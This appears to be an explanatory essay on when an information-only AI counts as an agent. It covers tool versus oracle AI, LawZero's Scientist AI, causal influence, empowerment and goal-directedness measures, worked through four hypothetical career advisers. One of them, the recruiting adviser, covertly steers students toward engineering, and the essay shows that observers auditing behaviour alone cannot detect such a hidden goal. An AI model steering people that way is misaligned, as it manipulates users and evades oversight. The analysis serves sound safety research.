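# Causal influence and goal-directed steering: when an AI that only gives information counts as an agent

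## AI systems that only answer questions, and the claim that they are not agents

An information-only AI outputs only answers, forecasts or advice, which people or other programs then act on or ignore. Examples include weather models and programs that read a scan and report the chance of a tumour. Warehouse robots and programs that trade shares on their own are not information-only, because they change the world directly.

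For more than a decade, some AI safety researchers have argued that systems that only answer questions are safer because they are not agents. An agent is, roughly, something that acts to bring about ends. Much of the worry about very capable AI is about agents that competently pursue the wrong end and resist correction because it would get in the way. A system that only answers questions seems to offer that competence without pursuing an end.

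Systems that only answer questions still change what people do. When a route planner recommends a side street to ten thousand drivers, the street fills with cars, though the planner controls none of them. Whether such a system counts as an agent depends on what "agent" means, and writers have defined it in quite different ways.

### Tools and oracles

The older name for an information-only AI is an oracle. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, defined an Oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". This definition counts answering as a way of acting. A machine far more intelligent than people would have great power to direct the future according to goals that might be flawed. Confining it to answers was one approach to that problem, but they did not think this made the system harmless, and they judged that even an oracle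 would be considerably difficult to control.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objected to this picture in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critical review of a research charity from the same year. He complained that discussions of oracles took for granted an agent trapped in a box. He had in mind something more like Google Maps, which scores several routes on things like distance and likely traffic and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route changes a setting and gets another.

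Karnofsky's claim was that Google Maps has no utility function that it tries to maximise. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the number represents how much a goal favours that outcome. He granted that an observer could fit such a function to the behaviour of Google Maps, as to any set of actions whatever. His point was that no such quantity drives the program, so it has no reason to trick the driver. He called this kind of system a tool, and he spelled out the contrast as two sets of instructions:

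- A tool calculates which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed set of data D. It then summarises the calculation for the user, including what A would probably lead to and which other actions score well.
- An agent calculates which action A would maximise P, given D. It then carries out A.

Karnofsky argued that wherever programmers can separate a program's calculation from the action that follows, they can have the program display the result instead of acting on it. He thought nearly all modern software allowed this. He also suspected that the same separation is possible for intelligence in general, though he said he was not highly confident.

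The two recipes share a first step, which already involves maximisation, so it matters a great deal what the program scores. A route planner scores routes by how long each would take if somebody drove it. Another program might score possible displays by how soon the driver would arrive after seeing each one. This second program could exaggerate a traffic jam to deter a driver who tends to take scenic detours. By Karnofsky's recipe it is an agent, and its only action is to change what the screen shows. Both programs only give information, and a user could not tell from the screen which one was running.

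Yudkowsky (2012) replied to Karnofsky on behalf of the Singularity Institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He called the systems "non-self-modifying planning Oracles", which classed them as oracles, the category Karnofsky had tried to keep them out of. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, noted that studies of superintelligent systems still typically imagined the AI as the mind of a rational, utility-directed agent, an abstraction that began as an idealised model of human decision makers.

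### Agency as a matter of degree

The current version of the claim comes from Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped to develop modern neural networks, and LawZero, the research organisation he founded. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a Scientist AI, a system that explains the world from observations instead of acting in it. It would combine a model that generates theories to explain data with a machine that uses those theories to answer questions. The proposal rests more on how developers train the system than on what a program does with its result, which was the basis of Karnofsky's case.

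*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, March 2026), LawZero's plain-language statement, gives the definition of agency behind the proposal. Under this definition, agency rests on three pillars, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree.

**Affordances** are the actions a system can take. A scale can only display a weight. A chess robot can move pieces on a board, and a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.

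**Goal-directedness** is the capacity to hold preferences about the environment and to favour behaviour that fits them. All else being equal, a goal-directed system prefers some outcomes to others, as a chess engine prefers winning to losing.

**Intelligence** covers learning, memory and reasoning, and the efficient use of what a system knows.

A system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three of intelligence, affordances (ways to affect the world) and goal-directedness. Fornasiere and colleagues hold that removing any one of these greatly reduces the risk. A brilliant system with strong goals but no affordances cannot affect the world, and a system with vast affordances but no goals has no reason to use them in any particular direction. The Scientist AI's designers limit its affordances and goal-directedness while making it as intelligent as they can. The design is still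 under construction, so claims about it describe what such a system would be like.

Restricting an AI to giving information limits its affordances less than it first appears to. Bengio and colleagues' example of zero affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who is fully conscious but almost wholly paralysed. A system that answers questions can do more than that, and the same paper allows that even an AI confined to an isolated computer has some affordances, because it interacts with its human operators. If millions of people take a system's advice, its text alone can have large effects. Whether such a system counts as an agent therefore depends mostly on its goal-directedness.

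In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere and colleagues class a language model that predicts human text as not goal-directed, relative to the body of text it learned from. They add that developers can easily give it goals afterwards by tuning it to follow instructions, wrapping it in software that sets it tasks, or using reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and so makes the system more likely to produce them. Most of today's commercial chatbots have gone through such steps, so even a chatbot that can only reply may be goal-directed on this account.

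A training signal is any feedback that a training process uses to adjust a system. In reinforcement learning the signal is a reward, and in simple prediction it is the gap between the predicted value and the recorded one. LawZero proposes to exclude from training any signal that depends on the effects the system's answers have once people use them, a property its researchers call consequence invariance.

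In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (July 2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues draw the clearest distinction between honestly predicting what agents will do and what will follow from actions, and being an agent that makes predictions in order to influence outcomes. Their predictor may forecast the effects of its own answers, but they call it disinterested because its training gives it no stake in which effects occur. They make this claim only about the predictor, and say explicitly that somebody could build it into a larger system that is an agent. *AI Safety* (September 2026), a restatement, illustrates the division of labour that supporters want. An agentic program might propose installing a software patch, and a "deliberately non-agentic" predictor would estimate the effects of installing it.

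### The textbook sense, in which nearly everything is an agent

Standard teaching in computer science uses a different definition. In Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, which many students learn from, an agent is anything we can regard as taking in its surroundings through sensors and affecting them through actuators. Roli's *Intelligent agents*, slides adapted from the book, lists thermostats among the examples. Weld and Fox's *Agents & Environments*, lecture slides on the same chapter, includes expert systems and Askjeeves.com, an early website that answered typed questions. An oracle is an agent in this sense because the box where the question is entered is its sensor and the screen is its actuator.

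The definition brings a useful piece of notation with it. Roli writes the behaviour of an agent as a function

f : P* → A

where P* is the set of all possible histories of what the agent has perceived and A is the set of its possible actions. A more common name for such a function is a policy: the rule by which a system turns what it is given into an output. Every information-only AI has a policy, and having one says nothing about goals. A thermostat's policy fits on one line.

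Russell told Scientific American, in *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming*, that the field has for decades viewed all systems as agents, and that "some of them are very simple". The article was about agents in the much narrower sense that technology companies now favour, meaning products that operate other software on a customer's behalf with little supervision. Chatbots that only produce text or images are not agents in that sense.

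The textbook sense of "agent" covers every information-only AI, the commercial sense covers none, and neither depends on why a system gives the answers it does. Neither can settle a dispute about safety, because each puts the program that scores routes and the program that scores displays in the same category. LawZero's definition at least addresses the right sort of question, and a small case makes it easier to judge whether it succeeds.

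### Four advisers

A student asks an AI adviser whether nursing or engineering suits her better. Exactly one does, and each is equally likely before anyone looks at her record. The adviser sees her record and replies with one word. She might be talking to any one of four advisers.

| Adviser | How it arrives at its answer | Answer if nursing suits her | Answer if engineering suits her |
|---|---|---|---|
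| 1. Accurate | Reports which career fits | Nursing | Engineering |
| 2. Fit-seeking | Gives whichever answer will get her into the career that fits | Nursing | Engineering |
| 3. Skewed | Always answers "engineering", because engineers are over-represented in its data | Engineering | Engineering |
| 4. Recruiting | Gives whichever answer will make her an engineer | Engineering | Engineering |

The last two columns describe ordinary conditions, in which the student tends to take the advice. The fit-seeking adviser does best by naming the career that fits, so its answers match the accurate adviser's. The recruiting adviser does best by answering "engineering" every time, as the skewed adviser does. Someone who read a year of transcripts could tell the first pair from the second, but could not tell apart the two advisers within either pair.

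Influence and steering are different in this example. The causal influence of an answer is the difference it makes to an outcome, measured by changing the answer and comparing what happens. Suppose a student follows the advice nine times in ten, whichever career suits her. The chance that she becomes an engineer is 0.9 if the adviser answers "engineering" and 0.1 if it answers "nursing", so the answer's influence on that outcome is 0.8. This is the same for all four advisers, because it depends on how she responds to the answer and not on where the answer came from.

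Steering is influence whose target is an outcome in the world, not the answer itself. A system steers when it chooses its answers, or something has shaped them, because of the outcome they bring about. As described, the fit-seeking and recruiting advisers both steer. The fit-seeking adviser's target is a career that suits the student, so its utility function gives a 1 to every outcome in which her career suits her and a 0 to the rest. The recruiting adviser's target is one more engineer, so its utility function gives a 1 to every outcome in which she is an engineer and a 0 to the rest. The accurate adviser only reports. The skewed adviser has a constant bias that pushes students towards engineering, but it does not steer, because the bias is not there to produce that result.

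LawZero's three pillars help classify some of these advisers. All four have the same affordance, a one-word reply, so if we suppose they are about equally intelligent, any difference in agency has to lie in goal-directedness. The fit-seeking and recruiting advisers clearly prefer some outcomes to others, and the accurate adviser does not. The skewed adviser is harder to place. Fornasiere and colleagues say that a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes, is not goal-directed if its developers train it in the standard way to fit its observations, but that it does have a preference if it artificially places double weight on one class. The skewed adviser behaves like the second classifier but came about like the first, since nobody added the extra weight on purpose. The classifier example also doesn't quite fit their definition, which concerns preferring one outcome in the environment.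 Extra weight on a class is a preference for a label, and a system could favour the label "engineering" without regard to whether anyone becomes an engineer.

An unintended lean in an adviser's answers matters because its effects can be exactly as large as those of a deliberate campaign. Suppose a thousand students, half of them suited to each career, all follow advice nine times in ten. With the accurate or the fit-seeking adviser, 500 become engineers and 900 end up in a career that suits them. With the skewed or the recruiting adviser, 900 become engineers and only 500 end up in a career that suits them. Replacing the accurate adviser with the skewed one therefore produces 400 more engineers and leaves 400 fewer students in a suitable career. The recruiting adviser, which is trying to produce engineers, produces no more of them than the skewed one. This raises the question of which of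 the four advisers are agents, and whether the size of their effect has anything to do with it.

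## Whether a large causal effect is enough for agency

On one view, an adviser is an agent if its answers change enough careers, regardless of what produces those answers. To judge that view, we need a way to measure how much the answers affect careers.

### Measuring what an answer changes

*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in defining causal effects by intervention. This means someone has to change the cause on purpose, not just consult records of what happened.

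Records can make the adviser's answers look decisive even when they change nothing. If students ignore the accurate adviser and enter the career that suits them, everyone who hears "engineering" still becomes an engineer and nobody who hears "nursing" does, because the adviser says "engineering" only to students whom engineering suits. The student's aptitude produces both the answer and the career. An experimenter can avoid mistaking this correlation for influence by replacing the adviser's reply with a word picked by coin toss.

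Suppose this experiment finds that students follow the advice three times in four, whichever career suits them. Writing do(...) for an intervention that sets the answer:

P(engineer | do(say "engineering")) = 0.75

P(engineer | do(say "nursing")) = 0.25

The effect of the answer is the difference, 0.5, for all four advisers alike.

A single difference works for two answers and two careers. For systems with many possible outputs, researchers treat the path from output to outcome as a noisy channel and measure it in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If a coin picks the answer, the student's career is also fifty-fifty, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. Once we know the answer, the odds are three to one, and the remaining uncertainty is

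−0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25 ≈ 0.81 bits.

The answer therefore carries about 0.19 bits of information about the career. No other mix of the two answers would carry more, so this is also the channel's capacity.

How much information the answers carry in practice depends on how often the adviser gives each one. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues argue in *Measuring causal specificity* that a measure of this kind is not well defined without a probability distribution over the values of the cause. If half the students suit each career, the accurate adviser gives each answer half the time. The skewed adviser always gives the same answer, so its answers carry no information.

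| Adviser | Effect of changing its answer | Channel capacity | Information its usual answers carry | Does it steer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.5 | 0.19 bits | 0.19 bits | No |
| Fit-seeking | 0.5 | 0.19 bits | 0.19 bits | Yes |
| Skewed | 0.5 | 0.19 bits | 0 bits | No |
| Recruiting | 0.5 | 0.19 bits | 0 bits | Yes |

None of these measures picks out the two advisers that steer.

### Empowerment

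Empowerment is the most general measure of how much a system could affect. Salge and colleagues define it as the channel capacity from a system's actions to its own later sensor readings. They give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open, because it keeps an option available. In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the system can reach.

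Empowerment is a maximum over all possible ways of acting, so it measures what a system could do, regardless of what it does. It also counts only effects that the system can later sense. An adviser that never learns what became of its students therefore has no empowerment over their careers, even though its answers change those careers as much as before. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) instead uses a version that measures the channel capacity from actions to future states of the world, which again gives the adviser an empowerment of 0.19 bits.

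Ruiz-Serra and colleagues stress that empowerment takes no account of goals. They prove that an assistant built to maximise a person's empowerment can prefer an interface that gives her broad influence over things irrelevant to any goal she might have. A high empowerment score also doesn't mean that the effects are important. A program that can put any of a thousand wallpapers on a screen has about 10 bits of empowerment, but a program whose yes or no decides whether a dam opens has only 1 bit.

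Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, nevertheless use empowerment as a measure of agency. Active inference is a theory from neurobiology on which a system acts to reduce its uncertainty and to bring about the observations it prefers. Their simulated agent stands in a T-shaped maze with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other. It can enter either arm, where it is then stuck, or first visit a cue that reveals where the cheese is. They compute its empowerment at three points:

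- At the start, left and right offer the same gamble, so the agent has two distinguishable options and an empowerment of log₂ 2 = 1 bit. They call this intermediate agency.
- Inside an arm, nothing the agent does makes any difference, and its empowerment is 0. They call this low agency.
- After the cue, each of its three actions leads to a different predicted observation, which gives log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. They call this high agency.

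The agent prefers cheese to shocks at all three points, and only its situation and knowledge change. Wilson and colleagues define agency as acting on beliefs and desires in a rational and explainable way, but desires play no part in these scores.

They also discuss a version called actual empowerment, which takes the agent's preferences into account. A footballer with the ball at his feet could send it almost anywhere, but in front of an open goal he will shoot, so his actual empowerment is small. They say an agent that always goes for the cheese likewise has an actual empowerment of 0. This makes actual empowerment a poor measure of agency for our purposes, because it drops to zero when the agent pursues its goal most consistently.

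### The case that influence is enough

The sociologist Bruno Latour held that anything that makes a difference to a state of affairs is an actor. Kettles, baskets and speed bumps qualify, because boiling water, fetching shopping and driving past a school all go differently without them. On his account, things can affect what people do by allowing, encouraging, suggesting or blocking it, not only by causing it. He did not think, for example, that baskets cause people to go shopping. He wanted sociologists to stop reserving action for beings with intentions, because he thought this made them overlook much of what holds societies together.

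An information-only AI easily passes Latour's test. In a dispute about safety, his view can also draw on the interests of the people affected:

1. The reason to call a system an agent, when the subject is safety, is to mark it as something people need to guard against.
2. People need to guard against what a system's outputs do to them.
3. What the outputs do to them depends on causal influence, and not on why the system produced those outputs.
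4. So a system with enough influence is an agent, whether or not it aims at anything.

This view has a lot in its favor. A student who would have made a good nurse but is now an unhappy engineer is just as badly off if the program wasn't designed to steer her. The skewed adviser produces as many engineers as the recruiting one. Aims are also hard to establish, whereas influence can be measured by random assignment with enough students. And Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that people can lose control through many individually unremarkable transfers, which doesn't obviously require anyone to aim for that outcome.

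If a large causal effect were enough for agency, a volcano would be an agent. An eruption can bury a town, and the harm doesn't depend on whether the volcano has motives. Latour could accept that the volcano is an actor. But if "agent" covers volcanoes, the claim that oracles are not agents is trivially false, and neither side of the safety dispute meant the word that broadly.

A tide table is a closer comparison to an adviser than a volcano is, because it gives information. Pilots use it to bring ships into harbour, and a misprinted time of high water could put a ship on the rocks. The table has a large influence on shipping but none on the tide, which rises at the same time whatever time is printed. Influence is always over some particular outcome, so it makes little sense to ask how much influence a system has without specifying the outcome.

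A widely used dictionary can change the language it describes. If a new edition changes the spelling of a word, much of a country may adopt the new spelling. The editor may have wanted to reform the spelling, or she may only have recorded what she took to be common usage. The new entry has the same effect on readers either way, and any aim was the editor's, not the dictionary's.

The problem is premise 1. People need to guard against eruptions, misprints and bad dictionaries, but not in the way they guard against an opponent. A misprint stays corrected once the printer fixes it, but a saboteur who wants to wreck ships may respond to the correction by forging another table. Safety researchers worry about agents largely because an agent may work around attempts to stop it, and we can't tell from the size of an effect whether its cause will do this.

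### Two ways to rescue the view

A defender could reply that agency comes in degrees, and that the volcano has very little of it. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) develops this idea in detail, describing agents by how far they have each of seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A motion-sensitive light switch has only minimal agency, because it triggers a fixed response to a stimulus. A sponge larva, which can swim towards light and find a place to anchor on a reef, has more. A grain of sand tossed about by a current has none, even if it follows the same path as the larva.

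The seven capacities include goal-directedness but not amount of influence. If degrees of agency depended on influence, the volcano would be more of an agent than most people. The definitions of expectation and planning also refer to goal-directedness, so this reply makes aims relevant again. Chai and Railton also observe that systems which only predict or categorise, such as programs that identify protein structures, are not usually called agents, and some of those programs have had a very large effect on science.

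Another reply adds the condition that the effect must pass through the system's own processing of information. This excludes the volcano, the printed tide table and the dictionary. But it includes a program that calculates tide times, which may have exactly the same influence on shipping as the printed table. It also includes all four advisers, because each turns a student's record into an answer. The resulting definition still doesn't require an aim, but it is close to the textbook definition, which counts thermostats as agents.

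The defender could tighten the condition by requiring the system to process information about the effects of its own answers. But LawZero's proposed predictor could forecast those effects without aiming at any of them. To exclude the predictor, the condition would also have to require steering, which means using the forecast to choose between answers according to their effects.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* grants that in a very broad sense agency is "virtually everywhere", since things that enter into causal relations act on one another. More commonly, the word means the performance of intentional actions. On this view, an unintended effect can still count as your action if it came from something you did intentionally. If you turn on a light and alert a burglar you didn't know about, alerting him is something you did, because you intended to turn on the light. A volcano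 never intends anything, so none of its effects can count as its actions in this way.

In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) sets strict conditions for agency, requiring forethought, intentionality, and the ability to regulate and reflect on oneself. She thinks current machines meet none of these conditions, so she classes AI as a tool. She also warns that people may become dependent on these tools and lose some of their autonomy. These views are consistent, because denying that a system is an agent does not imply that its influence is small.

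### Aiming well and achieving little

Agency does not depend on the size of an effect, since a poor marksman is no less an agent than a good one. Suppose one of two targets lights up, and a marksman always fires at the lit one but hits it only once in a hundred shots. Firing at the lit target instead of the dark one raises his chance of hitting it from 0 to 0.01. His influence on the outcome is tiny, but he is clearly trying to hit the lit target.

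MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure that gets this case right. It scores how much better than chance we can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a given goal with any level of competence. Multiplying the utility function by a constant other than zero doesn't change the score. Poor shooting has the same effect as such a multiplication, because it cuts the expected value of firing at the lit target from 1 to 0.01 and leaves the value of firing at the dark one at 0. The poor marksman therefore scores as high as one who never misses.

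Their Proposition 3.3 states that a system's goal-directedness towards a utility is 0 if none of the variables on which the utility depends lies downstream of the system's decisions. Every policy then achieves the same expected utility, so supposing that the system pursues this goal gives no reason to expect one action over another, and the best prediction is a random guess. The tide table therefore scores 0 for goals about the tide, as does an adviser for goals about its students' careers if they never read its answers.

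Some influence is therefore necessary on this measure, but no amount is sufficient. If a fifth adviser picked its answers by coin toss, they would have the same effect of 0.5 and carry the same 0.19 bits as the accurate adviser's. MacDermott and colleagues prove that purely random behaviour always scores 0, so this adviser would score 0 for every goal.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a related result about a person with a hidden goal. The information an observer can gain about the goal by watching events can never exceed the person's empowerment, because the goal affects the world only through her actions. Even if her empowerment is enormous, the observer learns nothing about the goal if she acts the same way whatever it is. The same limit applies to an adviser that is secretly recruiting for either engineering or nursing, with even odds. An observer who sees only the students' careers learns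 at most 0.19 bits from each, and identifying the goal takes 1 bit. The observer therefore needs at least six students to be sure of the goal, and in practice many more.

One might object that people can aim at things they have no influence over. Someone who dances to bring rain is aiming at rain, but by Proposition 3.3 her goal-directedness towards rain is 0 if the causal model is accurate. Wilson and colleagues distinguish the control a system has from the control it believes it has. In a model of the world as the dancer believes it to be, dancing affects the rain, so the proposition no longer forces her score to 0. Trying to bring about an outcome seems to require only believing that one can influence it, but steering the outcome requires actually influencing it.

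### Influence through a person's choice

Someone defending an AI adviser might say that its answers have no influence of their own, because the student makes the decision. She can ignore the answer, ask somebody else or choose a different career. On this view, the adviser doesn't cause her to become an engineer as directly as a volcano buries a town.

Students are free to ignore the information, but the definition of influence already allows for this. The figures of 0.75 and 0.25 describe students who can refuse, and a quarter of them do. If students always ignored the information, the two probabilities would be equal and the influence would be zero. Latour compared a driver who slows down near a school because of a sign with one who slows down to protect his suspension from a speed bump. Both drivers slow down, although the sign works through the driver's judgement and the bump through the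 threat to his car.

Free choices are also predictable in a large group. Nobody can be certain whether a particular student will follow the advice, but if a thousand students hear "engineering" and decide independently, about 750 will become engineers, and the number will rarely differ from that by more than 30.

Influence is less stable when it depends on a person's choice. Students who discover that the adviser says "engineering" to everyone may stop listening, which would shrink the effect of 0.5. But influence that depends on a person's choice can still be steering. The recruiting adviser steers through the student's decision, much as a salesman steers through a customer's.

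Her choice matters most in deciding who is responsible. If the adviser gave an honest answer, and she had time to think and real alternatives, then she is largely responsible for the decision. If it misled her about her prospects, she is much less responsible. The answer's causal effect could be 0.5 in both cases. People who never spoke to her can also be responsible. A university that gave a thousand students access to the skewed adviser without checking its answers bears some responsibility, whether or not the program is an agent.

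## The intentional stance: goals as what best predicts the answers

If the size of an effect doesn't make a system an agent, we need an account of what it means for a system to aim at an effect. The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered one that depends very little on what is inside the system. On his view, a system has goals to the extent that attributing goals to it helps someone predict what it will do.

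### Three ways to predict a machine

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, explained the idea with the example of a person who plays chess against a computer and wants to predict its next move. She could do this in three ways, which he called stances.

From the physical stance, she would find out the state of every circuit and apply the laws of nature. This would work in principle but take far too long. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that a computer won't reply because it isn't plugged in.

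From the design stance, she would ignore the circuits and predict from the program's instructions, assuming that every part works as designed. Most people predict an alarm clock this way. They see when it is set to ring and don't care whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

A player who takes the intentional stance toward a chess computer supposes that it has certain information about the board and certain goals, such as checkmate. She works out the most rational move given that information and those goals, and expects the computer to make it. Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so a human player's best hope was to treat the machine as an intelligent opponent.

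Ten years later, Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, made the bolder claim that a system really does have beliefs and desires if this strategy yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour. A thermostat only just qualifies. We can predict that it will turn on the boiler by saying that it wants the room to be warm and believes that the room is cold. But we could attribute only about half a dozen beliefs to it, and they are barely about heat, because the same mechanism, connected to different equipment, would control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train.

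A chess program qualifies much more strongly. A typical position allows many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are any good, so assuming that the program wants to win rules out most of what it might do. This assumption also works in positions nobody has seen before, and it gives a prediction faster than tracing the instructions in the program's code would.

### Scoring a goal against chance

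MacDermott and colleagues based their measure of goal-directedness on Dennett's idea. Its full name is maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. To score a system for a candidate goal, which a utility function U represents, an analyst takes three steps:

1. For every level of success at U that is possible, find the policy that achieves exactly that level and is otherwise as random as possible. Each of these policies is a prediction of how a system pursuing U would behave if it were that competent.
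2. Pick the policy that best predicts what the system actually does.
3. Measure how much better this prediction is than a guess that gives every option the same chance.

The randomness in step 1 keeps the analyst from assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and its competence. In symbols, for a single decision,

MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π[ log π′(D | S) − log(1/n) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, D is its decision, S is what it observes before deciding, and n is the number of options. Π_U is the set of policies from step 1. E_π is an average over the situations and decisions that come up when the system follows π, and the logarithms are natural. If the system makes several decisions, the analyst sums the bracketed expression over all of them.

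For a single decision, each policy in Π_U chooses an option with probability proportional to exp(β × the option's expected utility), where β stands for competence. At β = 0 the system picks at random, and as β grows it picks the best option more reliably.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a mouse that sees a piece of cheese to its left or its right, with equal probability, and heads towards it 80% of the time. U is +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. The best prediction comes from β = log 2, which makes heading for the cheese four times as probable as heading away, so the predicted probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The average log probability of what the mouse does is then

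0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

A coin toss would give log 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. (This figure is unrelated to the 0.19 bits that an adviser's answers can carry.) If a mouse always heads for the cheese, the hypothesis predicts its behaviour with certainty. The log probability is then 0, and the mouse scores log 2 ≈ 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options.

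### The four advisers' scores

Suppose again that half the students suit each career, and that they follow the advice three times in four.

Let U be 1 if the student enters the career that fits her and 0 otherwise. Naming the fitting career gives an expected utility of 0.75, and naming the other gives 0.25. A system pursuing this goal therefore names the fitting career with some probability p, which depends on its competence but not on which career fits her.

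The accurate and fit-seeking advisers always name the fitting career, so the best prediction is p = 1 and they score log 1 − log ½ = log 2 ≈ 0.69. The skewed and recruiting advisers always answer "engineering", which is right for only half the students. The average log probability of their answers is

½ log p + ½ log(1 − p).

This is highest at p = ½, where it equals −log 2. The prediction is then no better than a coin toss, so they score 0.

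Now let U be 1 if the student becomes an engineer and 0 otherwise. A system pursuing this goal answers "engineering" with some probability q, whatever her record shows. For the skewed and recruiting advisers, the best prediction is q = 1, which gives a score of 0.69. The other two advisers answer "engineering" half the time, so the best prediction is q = ½ and they score 0.

| Adviser | Score for "she enters the career that fits" | Score for "she becomes an engineer" |
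|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.69 | 0 |
| Fit-seeking | 0.69 | 0 |
| Skewed | 0 | 0.69 |
| Recruiting | 0 | 0.69 |

These scores separate the two targets, which no measure of influence could do. But like a year of transcripts, they can't distinguish accuracy from benevolent steering, or a bias with no aim from a recruitment campaign, because they depend only on what each adviser says in situations that actually arise.

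The accurate adviser only reports, yet it gets the highest possible score for pursuing the student's welfare, because the student wants a career that suits her and uses the answer to find one. The score therefore attributes the student's own goal to the adviser. Any accurate source will score just as high if its readers act sensibly on what they learn, so a regulator who treated a high score as proof of steering would have to conclude that good reference books steer their readers.

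On Dennett's view, a good attribution of goals should also predict what a system would do in unusual circumstances, where the members of a pair can behave differently. If students began to do the opposite of whatever they heard, for example, the fit-seeking adviser, but not the accurate one, would have a reason to change its answers. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG doesn't necessarily generalise beyond the conditions in which the analyst computes it, and suggest that changing those conditions might distinguish true goals from spurious ones.

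The scores also depend on which students ask. Suppose engineering suits four students in five. The skewed adviser then names the fitting career 80% of the time and scores 0.19 for "she enters the career that fits", the same as the mouse, even though it ignores her record. If engineering suited every student, all four advisers would score 0.69 for both goals.

An adviser that always names the wrong career also scores 0.69 for "she enters the career that fits", because consistent failure is as hard to explain by chance as consistent success. A high score therefore doesn't show that the system favours the outcome. MacDermott and colleagues note that an analyst could correct for this by making the score negative for any system that does worse than random at the goal.

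### Goals about the answers themselves

Both goals in the table are about what happens to the student. The measure would be useless if candidate goals could be about the adviser's words, because any system that always responds to the same input in the same way perfectly pursues the goal of giving those responses. For example, the skewed adviser scores 0.69 if U is 1 whenever it says "engineering", and the accurate adviser also scores 0.69 if U is 1 whenever its answer matches the record. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would not be very insightful to compute a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs.

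Their remedy is to exclude the system's own actions from what a goal can be about. They mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative, but this wouldn't help much with the advisers, since "say 'engineering'" is about as simple as a goal can be. Excluding the outputs also fits the definition of steering, whose target is an outcome distinct from the answer.

The outcome can be an early one, such as a student's choice of course. Suppose that once we know which course she enrolled in, the adviser's answer gives us no further information about whether she becomes an engineer. A theorem of MacDermott and colleagues then implies that the adviser is at least as goal-directed towards her choice of course as towards her career. An auditor looking for a recruiting adviser could therefore examine enrolments instead of waiting years to see who became an engineer. But the auditor couldn't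 tell from enrolments whether the adviser was aiming to produce engineers or only to fill the course.

### Whether the stance is too liberal

A common complaint against Dennett is that his test attributes beliefs and desires to everything. In *True Believers* he considered the lectern in front of him. Suppose it believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. If it is rational, we can predict that it will stay put, and it does. Dennett replied that the attribution adds no predictive power, because everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing and he had chosen its beliefs and desires to fit.

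MEG gives the right result here, since something with only one option can score no more than log 1 = 0. But a rubber stamp that always prints "engineering" scores 0.69 for producing engineers, as much as the recruiting adviser, if the analyst counts "nursing" as something it might have printed. By Dennett's standard the stamp should fail, because "it always prints the same word" predicts its output as well as the goal does. MEG is more permissive than the idea behind it because it compares the goal only with chance, whereas Dennett's reply compares it with the other ways of predicting the system.

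An earlier paper, *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), makes the second comparison. It starts with even odds that a system is an agent, described by a goal, or a device, described by a rule from inputs to outputs, and uses Bayes' rule to update those odds based on what the system does. The paper tries this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible goal is to reach one of the balloons, and a device's next move can depend only on its last move and the cell in front of it.

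When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable under the agent hypothesis as under the device hypothesis. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would have been enough, was still classified as an agent. One that ran in circles was classified as a device, and so was one that turned whenever it met a wall, although an onlooker might have said that it wanted to avoid walls.

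Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. They contrast it with the part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks moves without searching ahead. That part only reacts to the board, but describing it mechanically would take a vast list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short.

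The one-word advisers are much closer to the thermostat. Suppose there are a hundred students, half suited to each career, and two candidate goals (a fitting career and one more engineer), and the candidate devices are all the rules that link each kind of record to an answer. The formulas from the grid experiment give each of the four advisers a 0.93 probability of being an agent. The agent hypothesis scores higher because it has only one error rate to estimate, while the device hypothesis has one for each kind of record. But if half of the devices' prior weight goes to rules that ignore the record, the probability for the skewed and recruiting advisers falls to 0.49. The verdict on a system that always says "engineering" therefore depends on whether the observer included that rule among the mechanical explanations. Because the test uses only behaviour, neither version separates the members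 of a pair.

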